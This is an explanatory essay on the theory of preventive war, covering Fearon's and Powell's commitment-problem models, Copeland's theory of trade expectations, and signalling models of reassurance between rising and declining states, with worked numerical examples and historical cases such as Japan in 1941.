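# Whether rising powers can reassure declining leaders and avert preventive war

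## Why expected decline can lead a state to strike first

Preventive war is war that a state starts to stop a future loss of power relative to a rival. The leaders who choose it do not think an attack is imminent. They expect the rival to grow stronger over the coming years and would rather fight now than face it from a weaker position later. Bismarck compared preventive war to suicide for fear of death. The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War* (2011), sums up the reasoning as "better now than later", and historians have found it in decisions for war going back nearly three millennia.

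The rising state usually has good reason to avoid a war while it is still weak. It might therefore choose not to use its growing power, or even not to build it, in the hope of reassuring the declining state that neither attack nor coercion will follow. Whether this can work depends on what the declining state fears, which includes more than a later invasion.

A state is rising if leaders expect its power to grow relative to a given rival, even if it is already the stronger of the two, and declining if they expect its relative power to shrink. Levy pointed out in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) that a state can gain strength in absolute terms and still have a motive for preventive action if its adversary is gaining faster. Because perceptions matter, two rivals can each believe that they are the one in decline. Levy offers Pearl Harbor as a possible example.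 Japan may have attacked to consolidate its regional superiority before it lost the chance, while the United States had put pressure on Japan partly because it believed its own global position was eroding.

Pre-emption differs from prevention, though people often use the words interchangeably. A state pre-empts when it believes an enemy is about to strike and wants the advantage of moving first. Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in 1967 was pre-emptive, while its bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 was preventive because it aimed to stop Iraq from acquiring a capability it did not yet have. A government that pre-empts would generally prefer no war at all, whereas one with a preventive motive wants war, at least in the short term. A government with a preventive motive may still want the enemy to move first, so the order in which armies move is poor evidence of motive. Levy notes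 that German leaders in 1914 wanted to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that it would get the blame.

### What makes the motive stronger

Most declining states do not attack. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not use force to keep the Soviet Union or China from getting nuclear weapons. Levy argued that the strength of the preventive motive depends on how fast a state expects to decline militarily, how far behind it expects to end up, how likely it thinks a later war is, and how likely it thinks it is to win a war now with acceptable losses.

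Speed matters partly because rearming, finding allies and reviving an economy take time, and a state with two years rather than twenty may have only force. Leaders who are unsure how far a rival will rise may also take a fast rise as a sign of a large one. The expected margin of inferiority matters because a larger margin means a worse defeat in any later war and bigger concessions to avoid one. In his later article Levy adds that leaders care whether the shift is permanent. He attributes British appeasement of Germany in the mid-1930s above all to a belief that Germany's advantage would be temporary. Even a small shift can provoke a strike if it carries the rival over a threshold, most clearly the nuclear one. Such sudden jumps can come from a technical breakthrough, an arms sale or a new railway, and the usual statistical measures of national power (armies, economies, populations) mostly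 miss them.

Reassurance most directly addresses the third expectation. Levy quotes Helmuth von Moltke, the German chief of staff, who in 1912 thought that war could not be avoided and wanted it "the sooner the better". A leader who thinks war is certain can choose only when to fight it. The fourth expectation explains why weaker states seldom start preventive wars, although Levy notes that it applies only within limits. A state that is almost certain to win faces no near threat to its position and has less reason to hurry.

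Domestic politics can favour either war or delay. Leaders face the consequences of starting a war immediately but can leave the consequences of waiting to their successors, which favours delay. But people tend to take larger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and decline is a loss, so leaders may risk war to prevent it. These are hypotheses about a motive for war, and Levy can think of no historical case in which that motive was sufficient by itself.

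Dale Copeland sets out dynamic differentials theory in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), and Levy regards it as more fully integrated than the rest of this literature. Copeland assumes that states are rational, seek security and are uncertain about one another's future intentions. He argues that the state most likely to begin a major war is then the dominant military power that sees itself declining. In a system of several great powers, it needs a significant military lead because it must be ready to fight the others too. In a system of two, it may attack when the two are roughly equal, and sometimes even when it is the weaker. The danger grows when decline looks both deep and inevitable. Copeland therefore separates military power from economic and potential power, because a state can lead in the first while its inferiority in the other two makes later decline likely. His main opponents,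 A. F. K. Organski and Robert Gilpin, expected the challenger to start the war as it caught up. Copeland replies that a state that is still rising would do better to wait, since it could win the same war later more easily and with smaller losses. On his reading, Germany began both world wars only after its leaders saw decline coming, and declining great powers brought on seven earlier major wars.

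### Why the two sides cannot simply make a deal

Expected decline does not by itself explain why states fight. Because war is destructive, two governments could in principle agree beforehand on something like the division of territory or influence it would produce, and both avoid the losses. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that one obstacle to such an agreement is that each side has private knowledge of its own strength and resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it. He attributed preventive war to a different obstacle, the commitment problem. A bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it, and no higher authority can force it to comply.

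In Fearon's model the rising state makes a demand in every period and the declining state either gives way or fights. Once the rising state has grown, it will demand as much as the other will tolerate short of war. The declining state can see this coming. It attacks at the start if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after its growth, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that both states give to the next period relative to the present one. Roughly, war comes when the shift is large compared with the cost of fighting.

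The states in this model know each other's aims perfectly, agree about who is stronger, and want to avoid the costs of war. Neither need be greedy for conquest. In Fearon's words, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept", even if it does not fear invasion. He illustrates this with the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have had great leverage over the price of oil, though it would not have invaded the United States.

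Fearon's other example is 1914. Russia might have wanted to promise that, once its army was stronger, it would not press so hard in the Balkans as to endanger Austria-Hungary. He thinks such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Austria would have given way to a stronger Russia, which would have been tempted to push whatever its original intentions. Fearon argues that this logic made German leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war alone, since they seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would back down. His claim is more modest than the one he quotes from A. J. P. Taylor, that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, and it fits better with Levy's remark about sufficiency.

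*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) generalizes the idea. Each side can secure some minimum by fighting, and peace preserves a surplus equal to the total being divided minus the two minimums. If the rising state's minimum will grow by more than that surplus from one round to the next, no promise it can credibly make today will be enough to prevent war. Powell shows that the same condition explains two other routes to war. One is a large first-strike advantage, because a state that chooses to talk hands that advantage to its opponent. The other is a dispute over strategic ground such as the Golan Heights, where the state that makes a concession today will be weaker tomorrow.

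### A worked example

Suppose two states must divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and they value both periods equally. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes the whole prize in both. The declining state would win with probability 0.8 if it fought in the first period and 0.2 if it fought in the second. War reduces its payoff by 0.1. Fighting in the first period is therefore worth 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5 to the declining state.

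The most the rising state can offer in the first period is the whole prize, which is worth 1. By the second period the rising state will be much stronger. The declining state could then gain only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 by fighting, so the rising state will not have to leave it more than 0.1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1 to the declining state, which is less than it expects from fighting now, so it attacks.

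Yet both states could do better than war. If war also costs the rising state 0.1, fighting now would leave it with 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3. A split of 0.8 to 0.2 in both periods would give the declining state 1.6 and the rising state 0.4, each 0.1 more than war would. But both know today that in the second period the rising state can demand 0.9 instead of 0.2. In Powell's terms, the rising state's minimum rises by 0.4, from 0.3 to 0.7, while peace saves only 0.2. Even if the rising state took just that 0.7 in the second period and handed over the remaining 0.3, peace would be worth 1.3 to the declining state, less than the 1.5 it would get from war.

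If the rising state grows less, so that the declining state's later chance of winning is q (at least 0.1), peace is worth up to 1 + q − 0.1 to the declining state. This reaches the 1.5 needed to prevent an attack when q is 0.6, so the declining state can accept a fall in its chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.6 but not a steeper one. A rising state therefore has a selfish reason to limit its own strength, or even give some of it away. Fearon uses this reasoning to interpret an old diplomatic custom in which European states that gained territory were expected to allow their rivals compensating gains, which weakened the rivals' motive for attacking them.

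The rising state can also help keep the peace by making concessions now. At q = 0.6, it must give up the entire first prize to prevent war. At q = 0.7, it needs to give up only 0.9 of it, because the declining state can count on receiving 0.6 later. At q = 0.2, even giving up the entire first prize leaves the declining state 0.4 short of what it needs to accept peace.

The remaining gap could close if the declining state expected better treatment than the balance of power required. The figure of 0.1 assumes a rising state that takes all it can get. A declining state that was sure of receiving half the later prize would value peace at 1.5 and have no reason to fight, however weak it became. Making it sure is harder, because the rising state can hide its aims (a problem covered by a separate family of formal models) and, as Copeland stresses, those aims can change.

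The example has only two periods, and a longer future makes the problem worse. In Powell's version of Fearon's model, war permanently destroys a fixed share of the prize. If that share is a tenth and the states are very patient, a single, permanent drop of just over 11 percentage points in the declining state's chance of winning is enough to cause war. In Fearon's own version, war causes a one-time loss, which becomes negligible relative to an endless stream of benefits, so almost any permanent shift in power is enough if the states are very patient. The thresholds differ because the two versions count the losses from war differently, and neither is a forecast.

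### When war costs too much

If war is costly enough, the declining state has no reason to strike first, even if the rising state shows no restraint. With the original fall from 0.8 to 0.2 and a war cost of 0.7, fighting now is worth 1.6 − 0.7 = 0.9 to the declining state. Fighting later would be worth less than nothing, so the declining state can expect to get nothing in the second period. But peace can still give it the whole first prize, worth 1.0, so it prefers peace. A moderate rise in cost does not have this effect. Raising the cost from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the value of war to 1.4, but it also lowers the value of peace to 1.0, because the rising state will offer less in the second period if the declining state is more reluctant to fight. The gap therefore stays at 0.4. It starts to narrow only when the cost exceeds 0.2, and it closes at 0.6.

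Nuclear weapons are the obvious real example of what can make war ruinous. Levy cites Richard Betts, a scholar of surprise attack, who judged that for most of the nuclear age the likelihood of preventive war was "close to zero" and that pre-emption was considerably more likely.

American officials still considered the option in 1953, when President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the forces America would need to deter a nuclear-armed Soviet Union. He feared that bearing that expense indefinitely would drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship, and he wondered whether duty to future generations might require starting the war at the best moment. Powell treats the letter as evidence of a second mechanism, which needs no shift in power. Eisenhower apparently believed that deterrence would work but worried about paying for it year after year.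 In the simplest form of Powell's model, with very patient states, at least one side prefers war whenever war would destroy a smaller share of resources than the two sides together spend on arms to preserve the status quo. A rival that wanted to remove this motive would have to make deterrence cheaper, for instance by cutting the forces that the other side has to match.

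## Copeland on why present goodwill may not be enough

A declining state may believe its rival is peaceful today and still fear what the rival will want in twenty years. Copeland made this fear central to dynamic differentials theory in *The Origins of Major War*. A declining state's leaders cannot know who will govern the rival once it is strong. So even if both governments correctly judge that the other is satisfied, the declining one could still see a reason to fight.

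In Copeland's account, unlike Fearon's, the declining state does not know its rival's aims. Once stronger, the rival may prove more generous than it needs to be or more hostile than anyone guessed.

### Doubt about the present and doubt about the future

Copeland (2011) developed the point in an article on the work of Charles Glaser, whose *Rational Theory of International Politics* explains a state's choices by its material situation, its knowledge of its rival's motives, and its own motives. The material situation includes the state's power and whether attack is easier than defence. As for motives, a state may seek only security, or it may be "greedy" and want more for other reasons. Copeland admired the theory but thought that it made too little of what he called the problem of the future. A state that is sure its rival is not greedy now can still be unsure whether the rival will become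 greedy later.

If a rising state scraps weapons useful mainly for attack, others may conclude that it is benign, because a greedy state would have wanted to keep those weapons. But they have learned only about the government that gave them up.

Copeland returned to the problem in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). Richard Maass, reviewing the book in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), lists the reasons Copeland gives for a rival to turn hostile after it has grown: a change of heart, a change of leaders, or the exhaustion of its natural resources. A revolution could also replace the regime, and success could make once-content leaders want more.

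A signal sent today is much better evidence about some of these dangers than others. It is most informative about a change of heart, because a government that has sacrificed a lot for a peaceful policy probably holds to it firmly. It is weak evidence about a successor with other views, and weaker still about a regime that overthrows the one that sent it. A government can bind its successors only by doing something they would struggle to undo, such as dismantling a weapon that takes ten years to rebuild. Ambitions that grow with power are harder to deal with, because weak states of every kind have reason to behave well while they are weak, and a rising state's own leaders may not know what they will want once they can have it. The danger of running out of oil or ore does not depend on a state's character, so removing it takes a dependable supply from abroad rather than a show of goodwill.

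### How trade changes the forecast of decline

After examining in his first book what leaders do when they expect decline, Copeland asked in his second why they come to expect it, and found that trade was one important reason. Liberal theorists hold that trade keeps the peace because war would destroy it. Many realists reply that trade makes a state vulnerable, so it may fight to seize what it would otherwise have to buy. Jack Snyder's *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (2015) notes considerable evidence for each side. In Copeland's trade expectations theory, the outcome depends on whether leaders expect open trade to last. If they do, they expect their economy, and later their armed forces, to keep growing, and they have reason to be moderate. If they expect others to cut them off, they foresee decline and may consider war.

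Copeland illustrates his measure of dependence with an example. A state that trades with nobody produces 100 units. Trade raises its output to 110, but its industries specialise. If its partner then cuts off trade, output falls to 85 because the specialised economy no longer fits its circumstances. Its dependence is therefore 25 units. Liberals count only the 10 units gained from trade, while realists count only the 15 units by which the cutoff would leave the state worse off than if it had never traded.

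Patrick Shea, another reviewer, objected that the economy could adjust and return to 100. Copeland answered that this might take five years, during which the state's rivals might have grown to 120 or 130. A state worried about its safety would still see this as decline, because its rivals would have pulled ahead.

Because expectations of future trade matter, current trade levels can be misleading. Germany traded heavily between 1900 and 1914, but on Copeland's account its leaders had reason to think that other countries were preparing to shut it out. The United States and the Soviet Union traded little in 1972, but both expected trade to grow, and relations improved. By 1974 disputes in Congress had spoiled Soviet hopes of further trade, and Copeland links the renewed hostility that followed to this disappointment.

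A state's commercial policy can therefore directly weaken a rival's motive for preventive war. If the state can convince its rival that the rival will not decline, it does not have to prove that its own intentions are good. Often the stronger state must do the convincing. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, model a powerful state that fears the growth of a weaker one and holds it back. If the restrictions are severe enough, the weaker state may prefer war, even though it is likely to lose, because victory would free it to invest and grow. The powerful state could prevent this by promising to leave the other's economy alone, but it struggles to make that promise credible. This qualifies Copeland's earlier argument that a rising state does better to wait, because waiting helps only if the other side will let it grow.

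A promise to keep trade open thus raises some of the same doubts as a promise not to attack. A government can impose an embargo in a day, and a later government may want to. The trade promise is somewhat easier to believe, though, because both sides gain from trade every year and can lose those gains by misbehaving.

### The trade-security spiral

Copeland argues that two states that both want to keep trading may still destroy each other's confidence through what he calls a trade-security spiral. A state that worries about its supplies builds a navy to protect them or takes control of the places they come from. Its partners see it expanding and restrict trade to avoid strengthening it. The restrictions confirm the state's original worry and prompt it to expand further.

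In *A World Safe for Commerce* (2024), Copeland makes the danger more general, arguing that great powers always have an incentive to enlarge the area in which they can count on raw materials, investments and markets, as insurance against being cut off later. But they know that expanding too far will make them look aggressive. A rising state may accept that risk if it believes it will soon peak and begin to decline without a stronger policy. Copeland puts the United States after 1895 and China after 2007 in this position. A rising state may therefore abandon its restraint while it is still rising, even without a change of leader or regime.

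Trade also shifts power, usually toward the more dependent partner. Maass asked why a state that fears the future would let a rival grow rich this way. Copeland replied that refusing to trade has drawbacks too. Trade can win a rising state's cooperation, as he thinks American trade with China did from 1985 to 2010, and the rising state may run into trouble at home and never overtake its partner. In the meantime, the partner can threaten to restrict trade. This option makes trade acceptable to the partner, but it is also what the rising state fears.

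Growing dependence can even create a motive for war without any hostile act. Benson, Smith and Dong (2024) find in a formal model that a fixed cost of losing trade favours peace, while a cost that rises over time may trigger war. The two-period example from the previous section can be adapted to show why. Two states again divide a prize worth 1 in each period, but one of them has a 0.6 chance of winning a war in either period, so neither army gains on the other. War would cost this state 0.1 today, but 0.6 in the second period because it will depend more on trade. Fighting now is worth 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. If the state waits, its threat to fight will be worth 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so its partner need offer it nothing in the second period. Peace is then worth at most the first prize, 1.0, and the state attacks. Had the cost of war stayed at 0.1, peace would have been worth up to 1.5. These sums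 leave out the profits of trade. An extra 0.1 from trade would make peace as good as war, provided that the partner did not bargain it away.

The less dependent state can also have a preventive motive if it expects to lose its leverage. In *When Trade Leads to War*, Copeland (2022) sees such a motive behind Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, though he treats it as reinforcing other motives. A gas field discovered in eastern Ukraine in 2010 held an estimated two trillion cubic metres, about five years of the European Union's consumption. If Western companies developed it, Ukraine would no longer need Russian gas and could sell its own to Russia's customers.

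### What forty case periods can show

Copeland tested the theory on forty periods between 1790 and 1991 in which great powers moved toward crisis or war, or ended a long rivalry. He found that economic interdependence mattered in thirty of them. Trade expectations at least partly explained events in 26 periods (65 percent of the forty and 87 percent of the thirty). The realist argument from vulnerability did so in 28 percent of the forty, and the liberal argument in 7 percent. The categories overlap because Copeland allows two theories to explain different aspects of the same case.

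Responsible Statecraft's *Why great powers fight, and why they cooperate* calls the book's case for Copeland's approach convincing. Benjamin Fordham, the most critical of the three reviewers, was not convinced. He doubted that anyone could master the archives for forty cases, and noted that Copeland deals with the European wars of 1792 to 1801 with only two citations. Copeland answered that he had covered the ten periods that were not about trade briefly, usually accepting the historians' consensus, and had deliberately included some marginal cases that counted against him.

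Fordham's objection to the selection of cases matters more here. Copeland examined crises, wars and the periods leading up to them. He left out long stretches in which great powers had little conflict, as Britain and the United States did after their Venezuelan dispute of 1895–96. If open trade helped to keep that peace, the sample misses that effect. The count is good evidence that fear of losing trade often accompanies a turn toward war, but much weaker evidence of how often an open trade policy has prevented one.

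Copeland concedes that no one can directly measure what dead leaders expected, so he relies on documents, with statistics such as tariff levels as rough substitutes. Morelli and Sonno (2017), in *On Economic Interdependence and War*, suggest that geography and unequal natural endowments could help measure the effect of such expectations on conflict.

### Japan and the oil embargo of 1941

Copeland gives more space to Japan than to any other case. From about 1880 to 1930 Japan industrialised with imported raw materials and foreign markets, and its leaders accepted the dependence because they expected trade to remain open. That expectation collapsed after 1929. The United States raised its tariffs in 1930, and Britain and France turned to closed economic blocs. Japan tried to secure resources closer to home by extending its control over Manchuria and then over more of China. This made Japan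 look more aggressive and gave Britain and the United States new grounds for restricting Japanese imports of raw materials.

By 1941 Japan relied on oil that the Americans and the British controlled. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June, Japan had an opportunity to attack the Soviets from the east. That summer President Franklin Roosevelt cut off the oil. Japan softened its behaviour toward the Soviet Union and resumed negotiations with the United States. It tried three rounds of diplomacy that year to have the sanctions relaxed. Copeland reads the records of Japanese leadership conferences as showing that those who wanted a deal prevailed through all three.

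The talks failed because Japan would not commit to leaving the Soviet Union alone. In late November, when it was clear that Roosevelt would not relent, Japan's leaders moved decisively toward war, and on December 7 they attacked Pearl Harbor. They thought final victory was unlikely but that the alternative was worse. Japan might eventually have recovered from the embargo in absolute terms, but in the meantime the United States and the Soviet Union, which had plenty of oil, would have kept growing and overtaken it in regional military power. On this account, Japan was the declining state and the United States the rising one, although the United States was already far stronger.

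Roosevelt could have eased Japan's fear of decline by restoring its oil supply. Copeland argues that Roosevelt knowingly chose not to, because Japan would have used the oil to attack the Soviet Union. Soviet forces would have had to fight on two fronts just when they were needed to stop Hitler from dominating Eurasia. Keeping the sanctions in place drew Japan south, toward war with the United States.

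Shea objected that if expected losses of trade cause war, Japan should have attacked before the embargo rather than after it, and that if Japan was going to fight someone anyway, trade expectations did not affect the likelihood of war. Copeland answered that states are reluctant to start a spiral and try diplomacy first. He agreed that Japan was determined to attack either north or south, and said he was explaining why it fought the United States. This is a reasonable defence of his history, but it limits what the case can show about reassurance. Had trade been restored, Japan might have fought the Soviet Union instead of going to war with the United States in December 1941.

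Fordham also argued that assassinations and other pressures had helped determine who took part in Japan's decision, and that a different group might have accepted a smaller role for the country rather than fight a war it would probably lose. Copeland replied that opinions at the conferences were still diverse in 1941 and that military hotheads never took over the state. But records of what leaders said to one another are poor evidence about the people whom violence had already removed or frightened away.

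In 2022 Copeland applied this lesson to China. He wrote that China depended on Taiwan for more than 90 percent of its advanced computer chips, and that if Beijing came to expect Washington to cut them off, it might seize the island to avoid long-term economic decline. He advised President Biden to assure Beijing that it would keep getting the chips, but not the Dutch machines needed to make them. China would then keep growing but remain dependent. Copeland admitted that Beijing would object even to this arrangement, and that open trade could help China catch up and become a long-term threat to the United States. A policy that eases one state's fear of decline can therefore increase the other's.

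### Why preventive war is rare

No state can be sure of a rival's future aims. Copeland argues that because this doubt is always present, it cannot by itself explain why some declining states start preventive wars and most do not. The difference must come from factors that vary from case to case. Leaders consider how deep and how certain their decline will be, whether trade will stay open, and whether a harder policy would set off a spiral of escalation. Copeland rejects the view, which he attributes to John Mearsheimer, that states must assume the worst about the future. In his account, leaders treat a rival's later hostility as a risk to weigh against the losses and risks of acting now.

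Maass found this unstable because he thought the states in Copeland's theory accept signals that conflict is unlikely soon but ignore the chance of conflict later, when the balance has turned against them. Copeland replied that nobody can say in advance whether the pressures for moderation will outweigh those for a hard line, and that one has to examine each situation. That is plausible, but it makes the theory less useful for prediction unless someone specifies beforehand how much decline is too much.

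Glaser's approach suggests that declining states may also hold back because they have evidence that their rival is not greedy, and he thinks such evidence should affect what they do. A state that seeks only security can provide this evidence by accepting limits on its forces that a greedy state would refuse. The evidence can't prove how the state will behave in the future, but a government that is benign now is more likely to be benign over the next twenty years than one that is already greedy. A declining state that ignored the difference would make unnecessary enemies. In *Theories of International Relations*, Jervis describes a similar position among defensive realists, who think that world politics is often fairly benign. They accept that motives are hard to discern and can change, and they expect states to judge both present and likely future adversaries.

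The weight such evidence deserves depends on how long motives last. Suppose a hostile rival has a 0.9 chance of still being hostile in the second period, while a benign one has a 0.2 chance of turning hostile. If a declining state thinks its rival is equally likely to be hostile or benign today, it puts the chance of hostility in the second period at 0.55. If costly restraint by the rival convinces it that the chance of present hostility is only 0.1, that estimate falls to 0.27.

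In the first worked example of the previous section, the declining state could get 1.5 by fighting at once. Suppose that the rising state now offers it the whole first prize, and that a hostile rival would later leave it 0.1 of the second prize while a benign one would leave it 0.7. The declining state then prefers peace if the chance of later hostility is at most one in three, so the restraint is enough to prevent war. But if benign rivals had a 0.6 probability of turning hostile, the same restraint would lower the estimated chance of later hostility only from 0.75 to 0.63, and the declining state would attack.

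By 2024 Copeland had moved closer to Glaser on this point. In *A World Safe for Commerce* he argues that leaders estimate the future threat from a rival by combining trends in power with their judgment of whether the rival is a rational seeker of security or something worse. A rising state's good record can lower that estimate, but it counts for less when the decline ahead looks steep, because the declining state would then have little means of protecting itself if it had misjudged its rival.

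## What formal models say about believable cooperation

A rising state's cooperation is weak evidence of peaceful aims if an aggressive state would have cooperated too, and often it would. While still weak, an aggressive state would probably lose an open challenge, and the attempt would warn the declining state, which could then act to stop its rival's growth. The aggressive state may do better to cooperate, keep growing and make its demands later. The political scientist Brandon Yoder describes in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (2026) how this problem affected American judgments of China in the early 2000s. China had not yet tried to overturn much of the existing order, but some observers pointed out that even a China that wanted to overturn it would have cooperated, because cooperation let it keep its economy growing and avoid containment.

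Game theorists study this kind of problem with signalling games, in which one player knows its own aims, called its type, and another has to infer them from its actions. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own. In a pooling equilibrium, aggressive and benign states act alike, so the observer learns nothing. In a separating equilibrium, they act differently, and their actions reveal their types. In mixed cases, aggressive states copy benign ones some of the time, so a cooperative act shifts the observer's belief only part of the way. A costly signal is an action that a state with other aims would lose too much by copying. An honest state doesn't have to lose much by taking it, though in practice it often does.

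### How much trust peace requires

In the two-period example from the first section, two states divide a prize worth 1 in each period, and the declining state can get 1.5 by fighting at once. Suppose now that it doesn't know its rival's type. A benign rival would leave it 0.8 of the second prize, however strong that rival had become, while an aggressive one would leave it only 0.1. Let b be the probability that the declining state gives to its rival being benign. If the declining state keeps 0.8 of today's prize, peace is worth

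0.8 + 0.8b + 0.1(1 − b) = 0.9 + 0.7b

The value of peace reaches 1.5 when the belief b is about 0.86. If the rising state hands over all of today's prize instead, peace is worth 1.1 + 0.7b, and a belief of 0.57 is enough to reach 1.5. An extra 0.2 today can therefore make up for much lower trust.

The concession doesn't create trust, though, because an aggressive state would make it too. Such a state would give up 0.2 today to take 0.9 later, whereas a war now would be worth only 0.3 to it. Because both types concede, the concession doesn't change the declining state's estimate of the chance that its rival is aggressive. If that estimate was 0.5, the declining state attacks anyway, and half the time its rival would have left it alone.

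Cooperation raises b only if aggressive states cooperate less often than benign ones. Suppose b starts at 0.5 and every benign state makes a conciliatory gesture. If three-quarters of aggressive states copy it, the gesture raises b to 0.57, which is just enough for peace if the declining state also gets all of today's prize. For b to reach 0.86, which would let the rising state keep its 0.2, no more than one in six aggressive states can copy the gesture.

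Yoder notes a consistent finding that the greediest states reveal their aims immediately instead of feigning cooperation, because they would rather pursue those aims now than wait. Feigning cooperation also makes sense only if the declining state could otherwise protect itself in a way that hurts the rising state. If it could not, the rising state would do better to exaggerate its demands and bargain for more. Kydd and McManus (2017), in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, similarly find that assurances are necessary only when war would result without them. States therefore have the most reason to offer reassurance in the same circumstances that give aggressive states a reason to fake it.

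### Kydd's model of reassurance

The political scientist Andrew Kydd has developed the best-known argument that benign states can identify each other. His central result, in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a version of the model with simple payoffs. There are two states, each either benign or aggressive, and neither knows the other's type. They play two rounds. In each round they choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and after the first round each sees what the other did and revises its belief. A state's payoff in a round depends on its type:

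| What happens in the round | Benign state gets | Aggressive state gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other defects | −1 | −1 |

An aggressive state does better by defecting, whatever the other state does. A benign state would rather return cooperation than exploit it, but it loses just as much as an aggressive state if the other side exploits it. The two rounds differ only in importance. Each first-round payoff is the payoff in the table times a number α, so a small α means that the states begin with something minor. The initial level of trust, t, is the probability that the other state is benign.

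Suppose both states expect benign states to cooperate in the first round and aggressive ones to defect. An aggressive state that cooperates anyway loses α, whichever type it meets, but convinces the other state that it is benign. With probability t, the other state is benign and will cooperate in the second round, which gives the aggressive state 2. An aggressive state therefore benefits from cooperating in the first round only if α is less than 2t.

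A benign state faces a smaller expected loss. By cooperating in the first round it gains α if the other state is benign and loses α if the other is aggressive. When t is below one half, its expected loss is α(1 − 2t). It too can expect 2t from the second round, this time from mutual cooperation. It will take the risk if α(1 − 2t) is no more than 2t. The two types therefore separate when

2t ≤ α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t)

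If t is one third, the first round must be between 0.67 and 2 times as important as the second. If t is 0.1, it must be between 0.2 and 0.25 times as important. As trust falls, the first round's stakes must be smaller and the range narrows, but some range remains as long as there is any trust at all, because a benign state always loses less by cooperating than an aggressive one does. Kydd therefore concludes, in a line Yoder and Haynes quote, that benign states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

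If the stakes are too high when trust is low, even benign states defect in both rounds. If the stakes are too low, aggressive states have reason to cooperate in the first round and exploit their partner in the second. They do this some of the time when trust is low and always when it is high, because a benign partner would then cooperate in the second round anyway.

The result depends on the assumption that benign and aggressive states suffer equally from being exploited, but only aggressive states gain from exploiting others. It also depends on states finding an issue of the right size. At a trust level of 0.1, the range of suitable sizes is so narrow that two governments might easily miss it. Subjects in Yoder and Haynes's laboratory experiment also cooperated much less often than the model predicts.

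A more important limitation here is that neither state in this game is rising. If a shift in power doubles what an aggressive state can gain in the second round by exploiting a trusting partner, from 2 to 4, an aggressive state gains by copying a benign one's gesture whenever α is below 4t. The most that a benign state will risk is unchanged. If t is one third, the range of gestures that distinguish the two types narrows to between 1.33 and 2. If t is 0.2, an aggressive state will copy any gesture smaller than 0.8, but a benign one will risk no more than 0.67, so no first-round gesture can distinguish them.

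### How a declining state can make pretence less attractive

The declining state can influence whether its rival pretends. In the earlier example, where the prize is worth 1 in each period, suppose an aggressive rising state could challenge openly at once. It would seize 0.6 of today's prize, but the declining state would then turn fully against it and hold it to 0.1 of tomorrow's, for a total of 0.7. If it behaves well instead, it gets 0.2 today and 0.9 tomorrow, for a total of 1.1. Pretending is therefore worth 0.4 more. The declining state can close this gap by making patience less rewarding or an early challenge more rewarding.

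*Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder 2019) models a declining state that hedges against a rising one through limited containment, such as restrictions on its growth, that stops short of war. The declining state continues this containment even when the rising state cooperates. An aggressive state then gains less by pretending to be benign while it grows stronger, because cooperation no longer brings it unhindered growth, and it is more likely to reveal its aims. A benign state loses less from containment because it had no plans to use the extra power against its rival. Since fewer aggressive states cooperate, cooperation becomes better evidence of benign aims.

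In the example, containment must reduce an aggressive state's payoff from waiting by more than 0.4, while reducing a benign state's payoff so little that it still prefers to cooperate. These conditions cover only the rising state's choice. The declining state must also be willing to bear the burden of containment and to face an early challenge if its rival turns out to be aggressive.

In Yoder's model, the signals are informative enough to dissuade the declining state from preventive war even when the coming shift in power is large. Preventive war is rational only when the declining state knows that the rising state's aims conflict with its own. The drawback is that some states compete even though their aims don't conflict. In his 2026 article, Yoder describes the American response to China's rise in these terms, with uncertainty about China's aims leading to competitive hedging but not to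 preventive war.

A declining state should keep some pressure on a rival that is doing nothing wrong, because if good behaviour earned complete acceptance, aggressive states would have the most to gain by faking it. Haynes and Yoder (2024), in *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity*, identify a related tension between getting a rival to cooperate soon and building trust over the long run. A declining state that rewards every friendly act and punishes every unfriendly one gives its rival good reasons to be friendly, whatever the rival's aims. It may therefore get more cooperation but learn less about those aims.

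Hedging can backfire if a benign state sees limited containment as the start of something worse. It may then expand to protect itself, as in Copeland's trade-security spiral, and look like the aggressive states that containment was meant to expose. Yoder's conclusion therefore requires containment to hurt aggressive states substantially more than benign ones, without frightening the benign ones into arming.

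In *Putting Yourself Out There*, Schram and Yoder allow more gradual choices. The rising state privately knows how far its preferences match those of the declining state. It first chooses how much to challenge the existing arrangement, which affects how far power will shift. The declining state can then do nothing, go to war, or choose something in between, which Schram and Yoder call "hassling". In their model, the option of a limited response prevents war and lets the rising state communicate its preferences by holding back. They conclude that mistaken preventive wars against harmless rivals should be less common than prominent arguments suggest. Their model concerns hidden preferences, whereas Debs and Monteiro study a declining state that is unsure whether its rival is arming.

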